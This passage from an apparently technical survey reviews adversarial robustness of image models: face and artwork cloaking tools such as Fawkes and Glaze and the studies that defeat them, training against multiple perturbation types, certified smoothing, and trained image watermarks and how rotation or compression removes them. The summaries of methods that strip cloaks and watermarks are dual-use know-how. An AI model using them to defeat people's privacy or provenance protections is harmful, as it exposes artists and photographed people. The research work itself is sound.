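On CIFAR-10, random transformations reduced ordinary accuracy about as much as adversarial training did and gave less robustness. On Imagenette, they reduced accuracy less than adversarial training did but gave almost no robustness. Combining the two methods helped only on CIFAR-10. Sitawarin and colleagues think the attacks used in training were too weak, because those attacks ran for 50 steps and the improved attack needs more than a thousand before its effect levels off. They did not try training against an attack that long because it required too much computation.

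### Photographs cloaked against face recognition

People can also use small adversarial changes for protection. A cloak is one such change, which someone makes to a photograph or artwork before publishing it so that a model trained on the picture learns something false. Here the person seeking protection makes the adversarial change, and whoever trains the model responds.

In 2020, a team at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a program that cloaks photographs of faces. Face recognition systems use a feature extractor, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, with pictures of the same person getting similar lists. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe how the program moves a photograph's list toward that of somebody else:

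minimise  Dist( Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ) ),  subject to |δ| < ρ

Here x is the user's photograph, x_T is a photograph of a different person, Φ is the feature extractor, and δ is the cloak. The cap ρ limits how visible the cloak is. In one example, Gwyneth Paltrow's photographs are cloaked using Patrick Dempsey as the target. If a company trains a model on the cloaked photographs, the model learns the wrong features for Paltrow, so when a street camera later captures her real face, the model labels it as someone else.

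Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes gave at least 95% protection however the company trains its model, and 100% in tests on face recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They also considered companies that know about cloaking, and found that Fawkes withstood various attempts to detect or disrupt the cloaks.

A cloak must survive both the processing of the picture and the training of a model that the cloak's designer has never seen. Fawkes used techniques from adversarial training to help its cloaks work on unfamiliar models. According to the release notes reproduced in Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), a later version used newer face models and chose among models at random when computing a cloak. *Ulixes* (2020) explains that LowKey, a similar program, computes each cloak against several models and includes blurred copies of the picture. In the common template,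 T contains possible models as well as possible edits.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that no such T can be wide enough. Once a company has copied a photograph, the user can't change the cloak on that copy. The company can keep it for years and train on it with any method invented in the meantime, so the cloak has to work against every future model. Faces change slowly, and a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. A company that learns to defeat this year's cloaks can therefore train on this year's photographs and ignore later ones with better cloaks.

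The experiments used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities, and each was repeated with 20 different people as the cloak user. An ordinary model misidentified cloak users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people without cloaks. But anyone can run the cloaking programs, so a company can learn how they change a picture and train its model on those changes. A model trained this way misidentified cloak users no more often than anyone else. A separate model detected cloaked photographs with 99.8% precision and recall. Detection could itself put users at risk if the police took an interest in people who try to hide.

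A company that knew nothing about cloaks could still defeat them by waiting for newer models. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, worked well only against the model it was designed to fool. The April 2021 update caused a 100% error rate on its target model and also fooled three other standard models, but it failed against MagFace, a face recognition model published a month before the update. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a model that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues adapted from CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose image model. Both LowKey and CLIP appeared in January 2021.

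The same pattern appeared outside face recognition. Adversarial images made against four ImageNet classifiers of the kind available in 2015 fooled other classifiers of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

Updating the program did not help users whose old photographs were already online. When half of a person's photographs had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, the model that the update was designed to fool misidentified the person only 6% of the time. A single uncloaked photograph among cloaked ones also broke the protection, and most people already had ordinary photographs online before any cloaking program existed. Shan and colleagues had anticipated leaked photographs and reported success rates above 80% even when half the training pictures were uncloaked, but this required cloaked photographs under an additional, invented identity.

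The experiments were somewhat easier for the company than real life, because the pictures were neatly cropped and aligned and only one person at a time used cloaks. They were harder in another way, because they counted only the model's first guess, while the police might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also suggested that if each user's cloak depended on secret randomness, a company might not be able to prepare for it by running the program itself. Designing such a cloak was an open problem, and the cloak would still fail against a company that waited for better models. They concluded that people would need legislation to protect them.

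### Artwork cloaked against imitation

Anyone can fine-tune an image generator on a few works by an artist and then produce new pictures in a similar style. Glaze, from the same Chicago group as Fawkes, is designed to prevent this by changing an artwork so that a model represents its style as a very different one. A person still sees a realistic charcoal portrait, but the model might represent it as an abstract painting in the manner of Jackson Pollock. On the project's website, the Glaze team says it expects the change to survive processing such as screenshots, cropping, resizing, compression, smoothing and added noise.

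Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested four ways around the protection provided by Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, using works by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each of ten subjects, five people compared a picture generated after training on protected art with one generated after training on unprotected art, judging both quality and style. They would prefer the picture from protected art about 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

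The most effective method had a median score above 40% against all three tools. It did about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%). The result for contemporary artists matters because the Glaze team had dismissed an earlier attack, IMPRESS, partly because it did little against less famous artists. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the IMPRESS code themselves and reported several limitations in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*.

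Glaze also performed worse than expected when nobody was trying to get around it. When the model was trained with a publicly available fine-tuning program, people preferred the pictures based on protected art 30% of the time, although Glaze's own evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues traced the gap to small differences between their fine-tuning program and the one Glaze's designers had used. The designers had effectively anticipated one way of training the model, but artists can't control which one an imitator uses.

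The judges were online workers, not artists; most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Protection also varied greatly from artist to artist, and the tools offered no way to check whether an artist was well protected. Protection looked strongest for artists whose style the model couldn't copy well even from unprotected work, so Glaze may have contributed little to some of its best results.

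The Glaze team replied that the best attack greatly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. They added that the attack often damages the picture, especially faces, textured art and high-contrast work, so it may remove some of the style the imitator wants to copy. They quickly released version 2.1 with extra protection against this attack. Their main disagreement was about whether imperfect protection is worth having. They compared Glaze to antivirus software, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and expected artists to treat their images again as the tools improve.

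Updating Glaze is only partly like updating antivirus software, because a new version does nothing for copies that an imitator has already saved. Version 2.1 can still help with new work, and artists who would have posted their pictures anyway lose little by using it beyond some image quality. Hönig and colleagues emphasise the risk to artists who post work only because they believe it is safe. The Glaze team warns on its website that the tool is "not a permanent solution", citing the argument of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, and presents it as help for artists until laws catch up. The team also keeps the source code private to make adaptive attacks harder.

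Keeping a tool's code secret gives limited protection if anyone can run the tool and study the results. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) used examples made with publicly available tools to train a model to recognise and remove the changes those tools make to pictures. One of these tools is Nightshade, which is related to Glaze and tries to corrupt a model's training, for instance by making it associate an artist's style with unrelated concepts. LightShed identified 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and flagged no untreated ones. That figure doesn't apply to Glaze, but the paper reports that LightShed also works against Glaze and that a single model can recognise the changes made by different tools.

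People had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge. The LightShed researchers described their work as a call for better protection, which they hoped to develop with artists. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image models are now enough to defeat such protections, and warns that the threat may grow as these models improve.

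Small, carefully optimised changes to a picture defeated the random classifiers but failed to protect photographs and artwork. The main difference was who had to commit first. The classifier's designers had to choose a distribution of transformations, which the attacker could then optimise a picture against. Cloak users had to commit to a picture before others chose or trained a model that could resist it. A classifier's operator can at least replace the defence before the next picture arrives, but a cloak user can't replace the pictures that others have already copied.

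## Does robustness to the trained transformations extend to others?

A designer who has to commit first still decides what training should optimise, and the average and the worst case can favour different safeguards. Suppose T contains ten transformations. Safeguard A always survives nine of them and never survives the tenth. Safeguard B survives each of the ten 80% of the time. If the transformation is picked at random, with equal probability, A survives 90% of the time and B 80%. An attacker who knows A's weakness uses the tenth transformation every time, so A's survival rate drops to zero while B's stays at 80%.

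B's 80% applies only to an attacker who uses one transformation on every picture. An attacker who can try all ten on each picture and keep one that works may do much better. If B's failures under different transformations were independent, B would withstand all ten on about 11% of pictures (0.8¹⁰). B would stay at 80% only if the same fifth of the pictures failed under every transformation.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, therefore take the worst case separately for each picture. They consider several types of change, such as rotations and small pixel changes, and write S₁ to Sₙ for the sets of changes that each type allows. Let ℓ be 1 if the classifier gets the altered picture wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let E be the average over pictures. The two error rates are

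R_avg = (1/n) · Σ E[ max ℓ(t(x)), over t in Sᵢ ]

R_max = E[ max ℓ(t(x)), over t in any of S₁ to Sₙ ]

R_avg describes an attacker who must use a given type of change but can pick the worst change of that type. R_max describes an attacker who also picks the type, so R_max is never lower than R_avg.

### Random rotations and the worst of ten

Rotations and shifts make a good test because the attacker chooses only three numbers: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width. The strongest attacker in the paper tried 775 combinations on each picture and succeeded if any of them caused an error.

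They compared two ways of training on these changes. One applies a random rotation and shift to each training picture. The other tries ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each picture and trains only on the one with the highest loss. The table gives the share of pictures the network labelled correctly.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, random change | CIFAR-10, worst change | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, random change | ImageNet, worst change |
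|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random change | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, random training solved the average case and much of the worst case. On ImageNet, it raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten points. Training on the worst of ten raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures, but took about six times as long. Engstrom and colleagues raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet a little further, to 56%, by taking a vote among the classifier's predictions for several random rotations and shifts of each picture.

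Gradients are little help in finding the worst rotation. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 62.7%, while ten random guesses cut it to 20.1%. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so an attacker who follows the gradient usually stops at a local maximum.

Robustness to small pixel changes did not carry over to rotations and shifts. A CIFAR-10 model trained against the worst small pixel changes was only 6.0% accurate under the worst rotation and shift. On handwritten digits, the same kind of training cut accuracy under the worst rotation and shift from 26.0% to 1.2%.

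Accuracy depended on even a minor detail of the simulation. Rotating a picture leaves empty corners, which the main experiments filled with black. Models trained on black corners were significantly less accurate when the corners were instead filled with a mirror image of the picture's edge, and vice versa. Training on a random mixture of the two fills mostly fixed the problem.

### Training against several types of change at once

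When robustness to one type of change doesn't bring robustness to another, a designer can put both in T, but Tramèr and Boneh show that doing this well can be impossible. Their argument uses three common limits on an attacker. An L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value. An L1 limit caps the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. An L2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

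They study an artificial problem in which a classifier has to guess whether a label is +1 or −1. One strong clue usually equals the label, and many weak clues are each slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each with an average of 0.02 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 in that direction with a standard deviation of 100, so it has the right sign about 98% of the time.

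An L∞ attacker who can move every value by 0.04 can shift the average sum of the weak clues from 200 to −200 but hardly affects the strong clue. An L1 attacker who can change the values by a total of 2 can flip the strong clue from +1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on the weak clues therefore resists the L1 attacker and fails against the L∞ attacker, and one that relies on the strong clue does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can get its average error across these two attacks below 50%, the error rate of always giving the same answer. They also prove that nearly the same limit holds for L∞ changes and rotations, because a rotation can move the strong clue and hide it among the weak ones.

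The measured conflict is milder on real pictures, which are more complicated. On CIFAR-10, a model trained only on L∞ changes kept 71.0% accuracy against them, and a model trained only on L1 changes kept 66.2% against those. Without a trade-off, a single model could reach 66.2% against an attacker free to use either type. Training on whichever attack was worse for each picture reached 61.1% against this attacker, and training on both attacks for every picture reached 59.4%. Both were much better than training on L∞ alone, which kept only 16.4%. Across the experiments, joint training usually added 5 to 10 points of error compared with training a separate model for each attack, and the computation grew in proportion to the number of attacks.

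Whether training minimised the average or the largest loss mattered more when the attacks were more varied. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 models on L∞ changes, L2 changes, smooth warps and recolouring. The share of pictures that a model still labelled correctly under all four attacks was 0.7% when training used one attack picked at random at each step, 14.7% when it minimised the average loss, and 21.4% when it minimised the largest loss.

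Joint training can also produce gradient masking. On handwritten digits, Tramèr and Boneh found that models trained on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in these images are black, and an L∞ attacker can't raise any of them past the threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can, but the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so the attacks used in training didn't find these changes. The best model's accuracy was only about 50% once the tests included attacks that need no gradient.

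An attacker can also combine transformations that the defender trained on separately. Tramèr and Boneh split the attacker's budget between two transformations, for example using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed pixel change. This cut the accuracy of their best jointly trained models from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. They prove that if a classifier behaves like a weighted sum near each picture, such a mixture is no stronger than the more effective of the two changes alone.

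### Attacks left out of training

Joint training covers only the types of change the designer thought of. Advertisers, for instance, have altered their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found that training on strong elastic warps, which bend a picture smoothly, raised accuracy against strong warps but lowered it against every other attack they tried.

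The same group then built a larger test with six held-out attacks, including simulated fog and snow, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). A score of 100 means a model is roughly as robust to an attack as models trained on that attack. An ordinary model averaged 14.0 on the six. Doubling the L∞ limit used in training from 8 to 16 brightness steps out of 255 raised the score against L∞ attacks from 82.6 to 89.1. It also lowered the average on the held-out attacks from 42.2 to 37.5, a drop that testing only against L∞ attacks would have missed.

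Training on L2 changes transferred better, averaging 50.7. Adding L∞ changes to the L2 training doubled the computation and raised the average to 50.9.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested in more detail which training helps against which attack. They used models that classified a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and set the attacks to be about equally noticeable to people. Each row of the table is a model, and each column from L∞ to recolouring is an attack.

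| Trained on | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Warp | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| JPEG | 84.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 74.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% | 0.1% |
| Warp | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
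| Recolouring | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| Perceptual distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

The JPEG attack here makes adversarial changes to the numbers a JPEG file uses to store the picture, rather than just compressing it. Training on warps or on recolouring gave almost no protection against other attacks. L2 training helped against every attack, and worked even better against the JPEG attack than against L2 attacks. JPEG training, however, gave almost no protection against L2 attacks.

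The last row is perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues designed for attacks that nobody has listed in advance. They start from the fact that an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to keep the picture looking the same to people. To approximate how different two pictures look, they run both through a neural network and compare its internal activations, φ:

d(x, x′) = ‖ φ(x) − φ(x′) ‖

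Each training step searches for the most damaging picture that any kind of change can produce within a fixed distance of the original. In a study with about 14,000 human judgements, this distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a change. The resulting model had trained on none of the five attacks but withstood all of them on 32.5% of pictures, compared with 12.3% for the best model trained on a single type of attack.

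However, the model had not become robust to every invisible change. The group's own strongest attack, which searches directly for pictures that look similar to the original but that the model misclassifies, reduced the model's accuracy to 2.4%. The model was also less accurate on unaltered pictures than any other model in the table.

A much-expanded version of the unforeseen-attack test, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), covers models released as late as 2023 and adds eighteen attacks. Its main score is the average accuracy against eight of the attacks, including wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons and pixelation. People recognised 91.2% of the attacked pictures, compared with 95.4% of clean ones. A standard ResNet-50, a common image classifier, scored 1.6%. L∞ training raised this to 10.0% and L2 training to 13.9%, but the gain from L2 training was very uneven, with accuracy of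 39.7% against the JPEG attack, 11.9% against warps and 0.3% against the coloured polygons.

Perceptual training had a much smaller advantage on this test, scoring 26.2% on the 100-class subset against 25.0% for the best L2-trained model. Adding a penalty that keeps the network's internal features stable raised its score to 29.5%. The 32.5% and 12.3% that Laidlaw's group reported are the shares of pictures classified correctly under every attack, while Kaufmann's score is an average over attacks, so the two comparisons measure different things. Still, some of the apparent benefit depends on which attacks the tester holds out and how well tuned the comparison model is.

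Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their attacks with random settings instead of optimised ones, and the ranking of the defences reversed. Under random settings, AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple edits, kept 59.1% accuracy, compared with 43.2% for the L2-trained model. Under optimised settings, AugMix fell to 3.5% and the L2-trained model to 13.9%. AugMix did better on average but worse when an attacker could choose the settings, which is the same pattern as with safeguards A and B.

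DINOv2, a large model pretrained on many images without adversarial training, had one of the highest scores, 27.7%. A standard gradient attack using small pixel changes left DINOv2 with 15.3% accuracy, but a stronger set of attacks reduced it to zero. The eight held-out attacks use the same standard search, so better optimisation might lower the 27.7% too.

### Coverage that can be proved

For some families of change, a defender can prove that no attack inside the family will work. The best-known method is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer:

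g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + noise) = c )

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If an attacker shifts the picture slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. The vote can therefore change only so much, whatever the classifier f does. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove the tightest possible form of this bound. If the leading class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, the answer cannot change as long as the L2 size of the attacker's change is below

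(σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a vote share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ = 0.5 and the leading class gets 84% of the votes and the runner-up 16%, the guaranteed radius is about 0.5. More noise gives a larger radius for the same votes but makes the copies harder to classify.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. This means the classifier was right on 49% of pictures and provably stayed right on them under any change smaller than 0.5. A change of 0.5, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a standard ImageNet picture, alters each value by only about a third of the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can record.

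The random defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke also relied on random versions of a picture, but they had no such bound. The bound has a small chance of being wrong, because the defender estimates the vote shares from a finite sample. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) exploits this by looking for adversarial pictures whose wrong label provably survives any further small change.

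Noise of equal strength in every direction certifies only an L2 ball, the set of all pictures within a given straight-line distance, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains. Turning a photograph by 10° changes most of its pixels substantially, which puts the result far outside any ball that smoothing can certify. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, short for transformation-specific smoothing, therefore describe an attack by its settings, such as an angle or a blur strength. Writing φ(x, α) for picture x transformed with setting α, they look for a set S of settings such that

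g( φ(x, α) ) = g(x)  for every α in S

Blur is relatively easy to defend against because blurring a picture twice is the same as applying a single, stronger blur. The defender blurs the picture by many random amounts and takes a vote over the model's outputs. An attacker who blurs the picture first only shifts the distribution of those amounts, so the overlap argument applies here too. Repeated changes in brightness, changes in contrast and shifts also combine into a single change of the same kind.

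Two rotations don't combine exactly into one, and neither do two scalings. A rotated pixel usually lands between positions on the grid, so the computer has to blend neighbouring values, and rotating by 10° and then 20° gives a slightly different picture from rotating by 30°. For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues sample many settings across the allowed range and calculate how much the picture can change between neighbouring samples. If smoothing with pixel noise guarantees that the answer stays the same within a wide enough radius of every sample, the guarantee covers all the settings in between.

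The method certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for every rotation of up to 30° in either direction. Engstrom's worst-of-ten model kept 61.1% accuracy against the worst of 31 angles in the same range. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the gap only roughly indicates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof.

A certificate covers only the transformations the defender declared and certified. A certificate for rotations up to 30° does not cover a 31° rotation, and it does not cover a 10° rotation combined with a little pixel noise unless the defender certified that combination too. The smoothed classifier may still do well outside the declared set. Li and colleagues report good results on types of image corruption they had not certified, but those measurements do not guarantee robustness.

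### When transfer is plausible

Robustness is more likely to extend to a new attack if that attack works through the same mechanism as one in T. This is probably why L2 training helped against the JPEG attack. JPEG describes small blocks of a picture as sums of wave patterns, and the conversion between pixels and waves roughly preserves L2 distance, so limited changes to the waves produce limited L2 changes to the pixels. Training against the JPEG attack did not help against L2 attacks, perhaps because an L2 attacker can concentrate the whole change on a few wave patterns, while the JPEG attack limits the change to each. Two attacks can also look alike without sharing a mechanism, as the black and mirrored corners show.

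Transfer is also plausible when the new attack is a weaker version of one in T, provided training reduced the worst-case error and not only the average. Widening T to include the attack doesn't always help. Engstrom's group trained on the worst of ten rotations from a range of 40° instead of 30°, with slightly larger shifts. This raised accuracy under the worst change in the original range from 69.2% to 71.2% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 52.8% to 50.2% on ImageNet.

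The most general approach is to train against every transformation that preserves some property the attacker needs to keep. Perceptual training works this way, and it transferred to warps and recolouring because very different kinds of attack move a picture by similar perceptual distances. But the approach depends on the attacker needing that property. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude adversarial patches from their threat model because a patch can visibly alter a picture without changing what it shows, and someone who sticks a printed patch on a stop sign may not care whether people can see it.

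## Can an image watermark be trained to survive removal?

A person removing a watermark usually wants a picture that looks as good as the original but rarely needs it to match pixel by pixel, so they can choose from a wide range of edits. Governments have nonetheless begun to rely on watermarks. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that China requires them on AI-generated content and that the European Union's AI Act includes machine-readable watermarks among its transparency requirements. A watermark can also fail through forgery, when someone copies a valid mark onto a picture the generator never made, but training against distortions addresses only removal.

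### Encoder, noise layer and decoder

Most trained image watermarks follow the design of HiDDeN, the 2018 system. Each training step starts with an ordinary picture x and a random message m, for example 64 zeros and ones. A neural network called the encoder combines them into a marked picture, x_w, that should look like x. The noise layer then applies a distortion t drawn from T. A second network, the decoder, receives the distorted picture and guesses the message. The training program adds up two errors and adjusts both networks to reduce the total:

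minimise  E[ λ₁ · ‖m − Dec(t(x_w))‖² + λ₂ · ‖x − x_w‖² ],  with x_w = Enc(x, m)

The λ₁ term measures the error in the message, and the λ₂ term measures the visible change to the picture. Because the two networks train together, the encoder can learn to place the signal where the decoder can still detect it after the distortion. HiDDeN also trains a third network to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, which pushes the encoder to hide the mark better.

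The balance between the two errors can change during training. *Meta-FC* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with λ₁ at 5 and λ₂ at 1 so that the networks first learn to pass a message at all. It then gradually lowers λ₁ to 1 and raises λ₂ to 15 to make the mark less visible.

A decoder outputs a message for every picture, even an unmarked one, in which about half the bits match the expected message by chance. The detector therefore reports a mark only when the number of matching bits reaches a threshold. For a 30-bit message, requiring 26 matches keeps false alarms below one in 10,000 and tolerates four wrong bits. At the same false-alarm limit, a 256-bit message needs about 159 matches, so 38% of the bits can be wrong. Recovering the whole message is harder. If each of 64 bits were right 98% of the time, independently, the whole message would be intact only about 27% of the time.

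Longer messages make detection easier but leave less signal for each bit. In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks and found that a 1,024-bit mark was no more robust than a 256-bit one. They detected HiDDeN's 30-bit mark in 82% of attacked pictures when they allowed false alarms on one in 10 unmarked pictures, but in only 1% when they allowed them on one in 100 million.

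StegaStamp (2020) added simulated camera noise and changes of viewpoint to HiDDeN's noise layer so that a mark would survive printing and re-photographing. These transformations resemble the ones used to design the printed turtle. In WARP, StegaStamp had the best overall robustness among marks added to finished pictures, but it scored worst on three standard measures of visible change.

Stable Signature (2023) builds the watermark into an image generator. It first trains a HiDDeN-style encoder and decoder with a noise layer that includes cropping and JPEG compression. It then fine-tunes the last part of the generator, which turns the model's internal representation into pixels, until the trained decoder can read a fixed message in every picture the generator produces. Marking a picture therefore takes no extra time.

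### Compression and other steps without a gradient

JPEG's rounding blocks the gradient, so designers often train on smooth approximations that weaken the fine detail JPEG tends to discard. These approximations never match real compression exactly. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (September 2026) describes several ways around this.

MBRS (2021) applies real JPEG, simulated JPEG or no distortion, chosen at random, to each batch of training images. The real JPEG batches train the decoder on actual compressed images, and the simulated ones let the gradient reach the encoder. Other designers train a separate network on before-and-after pairs to imitate the distortion. This is useful for video compression, which no simple formula approximates well.

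A third approach doesn't need a gradient through the distortion. The designer trains the encoder and decoder together on undistorted pictures, freezes the encoder, and then trains only the decoder on distorted ones. Any program can therefore apply the distortion, including a real video codec. MBRS objects that an encoder that never encounters the distortion can't learn where to put the message so that it survives.

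The 2026 analysis measured how much this matters, using a watermark that divides a 256×256-pixel image into 64 blocks and hides one bit in each. Four decoders read images from the same frozen encoder. The table gives the share of bits each decoder got wrong, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Distortion in the test | Decoder trained without distortions | Trained on colour changes and blur | Also trained on H.264 video compression | Also trained on JPEG |
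|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light H.264 compression | 10.9% | 13.2% | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 28.8% | 32.9% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| Blur | 1.6% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Random black and white pixels | 40.5% | 7.5% | 48.0% | 44.7% |

Training a decoder on compression made it worse at reading compressed pictures. It also removed the resistance to black and white pixels that the colour-and-blur decoder had gained without training on them. The decoders were able to learn, since all three fine-tuned ones nearly eliminated errors from blur. The encoder had probably placed the signal in detail that compression deletes, so the decoder had nothing to read. Training on a target it couldn't meet may also have made the decoder lose solutions that worked for other distortions.

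These measurements cover one decoder architecture. They are compatible with the results of Video Seal, which trains the encoder and decoder jointly on distortions before fine-tuning the decoder alone. The Video Seal paper reports that the extra stage did improve watermark reading after H.264 compression.

### Rehearsing unknown distortions and ordering known ones

Even with joint training, most designers draw only one distortion for each batch. Li and colleagues argue that successive batches then pull the networks in conflicting directions, and that the networks learn tricks for particular distortions instead of a signal that survives them all. Their training method, Meta-FC, rehearses an encounter with something unfamiliar in every batch:

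1. Set one distortion aside from the pool, chosen at random.
2. Compute the message error on the others and make a temporary update to both networks.
3. Measure how well the updated networks handle the distortion set aside.
4. Return to the original networks and adjust them to reduce the errors from both steps, along with the visible change.

A further penalty makes the decoder's internal features for a distorted picture resemble those for the undistorted one.

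Every distortion in the training pool takes a turn at being set aside, so none is really unknown to the watermark system. To test unseen distortions, Li and colleagues trained five existing watermark systems on two kinds of blur and two kinds of noise, then tested them on eight other distortions, including JPEG compression, cropping and changes in contrast. Compared with training on one distortion per batch, Meta-FC raised the average share of correctly read bits from 88.6% to 90.9%. Some gains were much larger. With MBRS, one of the five systems, accuracy after JPEG compression rose from 60.3% to 73.7% on one set of photographs.

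The rehearsal step accounts for most of this gain. Training on several distortions per batch without rehearsal reached only 89.0% accuracy, while the method without the feature penalty reached 91.0%. The penalty helped with combinations of distortions instead, raising accuracy from 90.4% to 92.7%. Meta-FC took about 30% to 70% longer to train, depending on the system. None of the eight test distortions rotated the picture or redrew its content. Li and colleagues say no training strategy alone can make a watermark fully resistant to completely unseen types of attack.

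The order of training can matter as well as the choice of transformations. RecoverMark, by An, Ye and colleagues (2026), hides a compressed copy of a person's face in the background of the same photograph. If someone later swaps the face, the decoder can recover the original from the background and show which part changed. The method assumes that a forger can process the background lightly but can't visibly alter it, because a viewer could compare it with the real place.

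An and colleagues trained the networks without distortions first, then added distortions one at a time. They began with the strongest, an attack that redraws the picture with a generative model, and spent half of this second stage on it before adding JPEG, noise and smoothing. When they introduced the redrawing attack later instead, the system did not learn to resist it effectively. They suspect that training on easy distortions first lets the networks settle on a fragile way of hiding the message, which later training doesn't change. To show the effect of order, they give example pictures but no error rates.

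After an attacker edited the face and redrew the whole picture, RecoverMark located the edit with an F1 score of 0.855, where 1 means it marked exactly the altered pixels. The best competing method scored 0.105. Only RecoverMark had trained on this attack, so the comparison mainly shows that this training worked. Against an attack it hadn't trained on, RecoverMark still scored 0.842, compared with 0.438 for the best competitor. But it scored only 0.56 to 0.60 when the attacker removed patches of the picture, and in one of those tests a competitor scored 0.911.

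### Ordinary edits, rotation and overwriting

Many recent watermarks in WARP withstood moderate JPEG compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops, which are the edits designers usually put in the noise layer. But a 30° rotation defeated most of these watermarks, including some that easily withstood compression and noise.

Rotation does so much damage because it changes where the decoder has to look for the message. The 2026 analysis shows this with its block-based mark, this time using an encoder and decoder trained without distortions. Halving the brightness changed the pixel values by almost the same amount as cropping away half the picture and enlarging the rest to full size. But the decoder got only 0.01% of bits wrong after the brightness change, compared with 49% after the crop. Across 31 attacks, the amount of pixel change barely correlated with the damage to the message.

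Blanking out a fifth of the picture caused a 9% error rate, close to the 10% expected if the decoder guessed the missing fifth and read everything else correctly. The mark was still in the cropped picture, but the decoder read each bit from the wrong place. Smaller blocks make this worse. A 10° rotation caused 22% errors when the blocks were 32 pixels wide and 50% when they were 2 pixels wide.

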